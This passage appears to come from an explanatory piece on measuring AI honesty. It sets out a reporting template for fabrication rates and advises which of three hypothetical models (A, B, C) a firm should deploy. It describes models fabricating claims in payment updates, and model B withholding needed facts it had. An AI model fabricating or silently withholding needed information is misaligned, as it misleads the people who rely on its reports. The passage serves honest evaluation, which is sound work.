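| Raw counts | Messages and fabrications in each situation | B: 6 of 300 easy, 10 of 50 hard |
| Overall rates | Speaking rate, per-message rate and per-opportunity rate | B: 35%, 4.6%, 1.6% |
| Message size | Claims per message | One each |
| Matched rate | Situations, their weights and the result | Half easy, half hard: 11%, 11%, 3% |
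| Forced rate | Exact instructions, the result for each, and refusals | B at hard opportunities: 20% or 45% |
| Withholding | Needed facts the model had but did not pass on | 50, 200 and 50 of 500 |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, confidence level, method and allowance for clustering | B, hard: 11% to 33% (95%, Wilson, no clustering) |
| Labels | Judges, human labels per model, and error rates | Assumed correct |
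| Unsupported conclusions | Claims that readers might wrongly infer | "B is more honest than A" |

Much of the form would be empty for the AI Village emails, partly because Tekofsky doesn't say how many opportunities to write each agent had.

### What each user should conclude

A firm whose agent may stay silent should normally choose C. B made slightly fewer false statements, but the difference could be due to chance, and B left out four times as many payments that the colleague needed to know about. B makes sense only if a fabrication would be extremely harmful and somebody else will notice the missing updates.

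If the agent must write at every opportunity, C is again the best choice, provided its own forced test confirms this. A would fabricate in about 11% of its messages, and so would B if its forced rate in hard situations is 20%. If that rate is 45%, B would fabricate in 23.5% of all its messages and be by far the worst choice.

If a firm can guarantee that the payment record is always in the prompt, it has no reason to prefer C to A on these data. B would fabricate at the same rate as the other two but still send fewer of the updates the firm needs.

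An evaluator who publishes a ranking should put C first for messages sent in similar situations and leave the order of A and B open. Calling B the most honest model because it had only 16 fabrications would be a mistake.

B's developer should try to get B to write more when it has the facts. If B wrote at 450 easy opportunities, as A and C do, and kept its 2% rate there, it would send 150 more updates with about three more fabrications. Its fabrication rate per message would fall from 4.6% to 3.8%. Unless B first learns to tell its colleague that the record is missing, encouraging it to write more in every situation would be risky, especially if its forced rate is 45%.
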